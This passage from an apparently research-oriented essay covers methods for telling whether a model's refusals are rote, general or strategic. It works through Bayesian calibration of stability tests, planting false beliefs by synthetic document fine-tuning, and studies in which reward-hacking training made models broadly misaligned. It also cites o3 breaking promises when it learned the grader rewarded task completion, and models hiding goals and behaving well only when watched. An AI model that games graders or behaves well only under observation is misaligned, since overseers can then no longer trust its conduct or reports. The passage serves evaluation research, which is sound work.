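- Generalized refusals fail 30 percent of the time.

If no rote refusals come from heavily repeated examples, then by Bayes' rule

chance of rote after a failure = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73 percent

The evaluator should now consider the refusal more likely rote than general, but the chance that it is general is still more than one in four. If half of rote refusals come from heavily repeated examples, the failure rate for rote refusals as a whole drops to 50 percent, so the same failure is weaker evidence that the refusal is rote. The table gives the results for different shares of heavily repeated examples.

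| Share of rote refusals learned from heavily repeated examples | Chance of rote if the refusal fails | Chance of rote if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% |
| Half | 63% | 42% |
| Four-fifths | 52% | 49% |

In the last row, the evaluator would learn almost nothing from either result. The evaluator could fix this by deleting all copies of a request together, which should raise the failure rate for repeated examples.

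A fine-tuning test needs its own rates, since recollected text in the Pythia models seemed to survive further training better than recited text did.

Failures of the same test on different seeds are not independent evidence. When the same deletion removes the same refusal in two runs, the second run mainly confirms that the first was not a fluke. The probability that the behavior is rote therefore stays below the 88 percent that two independent failures would give.

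### Held-out situations and belief depth

Testing the model in new situations measures generalization more directly and requires less access. The situations must differ enough from the training data, because OpenAI's documents about good and bad AI behavior had consistent effects only on questions similar to that data. In conversations, models trained on either kind of document scored higher than a model trained on neither. An evaluator who compared only the model trained on good documents with the model trained on neither would have attributed the higher score to the documents' message, even though documents with the opposite message also raised scores.

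Researchers have also developed tests for how deeply a model holds a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on invented articles and reports that treat the claim as true. They defined belief depth by these properties:

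- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps the claim after instructions to doubt it, or in a debate with another model that argues against it.
- **Internal representation:** a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, trained to tell true statements from false ones, labels the claim as true.

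Claims planted by a prompt affected related tasks, but models often dropped them when challenged. Direct edits did poorly on most measures. Synthetic documents often produced beliefs that passed all the tests, but not for absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A stricter classifier, trained on planted claims as well as ordinary facts, still identified most of the planted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones.

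Like PEARL, the robustness tests change only the prompt, and *Shallow Beliefs* shows that such tests can miss that a belief is shallow. Jose and Stastny trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting *reward hacking*, or cheating to get a high score, as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. But learning to cheat still made the model misbehave more broadly, which should not have happened if the belief were deep.

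They next used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. It became broadly misaligned anyway. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Inoculation prompts that called cheating acceptable did prevent the effect in models that had not read the documents.

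The documents could influence later learning when they did not have to override an existing association. A model that had read that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more answers based on consequences after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new link between traits more easily than they can break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and general bad behavior.

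Further training therefore revealed something the belief tests had missed. But Jose and Stastny measured what the model learned next, while a stability score measures how much of an old behavior remains. An evaluator can measure both in the same run.

A stability test adds the most when models perform equally well on every available new case, as with the models that had learned about music early or late and differed only after training on chemistry. It is also the right test when the evaluator is worried about the effects of further training, for example because customers will fine-tune the model. It adds little when a refusal has already failed on new requests, because the evaluator then already knows the refusal is narrow. If the score mostly tracks how many refusals were in the training data, someone with access to the data could count them instead.

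The calibration should take this overlap into account. Suppose that, among refusals that pass the same tests on new cases, 40 percent of the narrow ones and 35 percent of the general ones fail the stability test. A failure then raises a 50 percent belief that a refusal is narrow to only 53 percent. The rates from the earlier example would have overstated the evidence because they included refusals that simpler tests had already shown to be narrow.

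### Good behavior for strategic reasons

A model could refuse to help with burglary because it expects a grader to reward refusals. It would refuse new requests too, since it could work out which responses the grader would reward. It might also keep refusing after long training on chemistry, which gives it no reason to change that expectation. The refusals would then be both general and stable, but they could disappear when the model thought nobody was checking.

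Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model acts exactly like one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, they trained copies of o3 on opposite sets of documents. One set said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They then gave the copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

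A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning from one set of documents that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent after learning from another set that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Both sets made the earlier version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A test with only one set could not have separated this general effect from the model's response to what the grader rewarded.

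The claims went into training documents because a model given them in a prompt may respond as if it were being tested. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that models set up to hide a goal often behaved well even after being told in a prompt that monitoring was off, so good behavior in an ordinary test is weak evidence against a hidden goal.

This kind of experiment, unlike a stability test, changes one possible reason for a behavior and measures whether the behavior changes with it. An evaluator could test the burglary refusal this way by training two copies of the model on different documents. The first copy's documents would say that graders reward refusals, and the second's would say that graders reward compliance. Both sets would say that the developers want refusals. If only the first copy kept refusing, the refusal would depend on what graders reward,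 even if it had been stable under every other perturbation.
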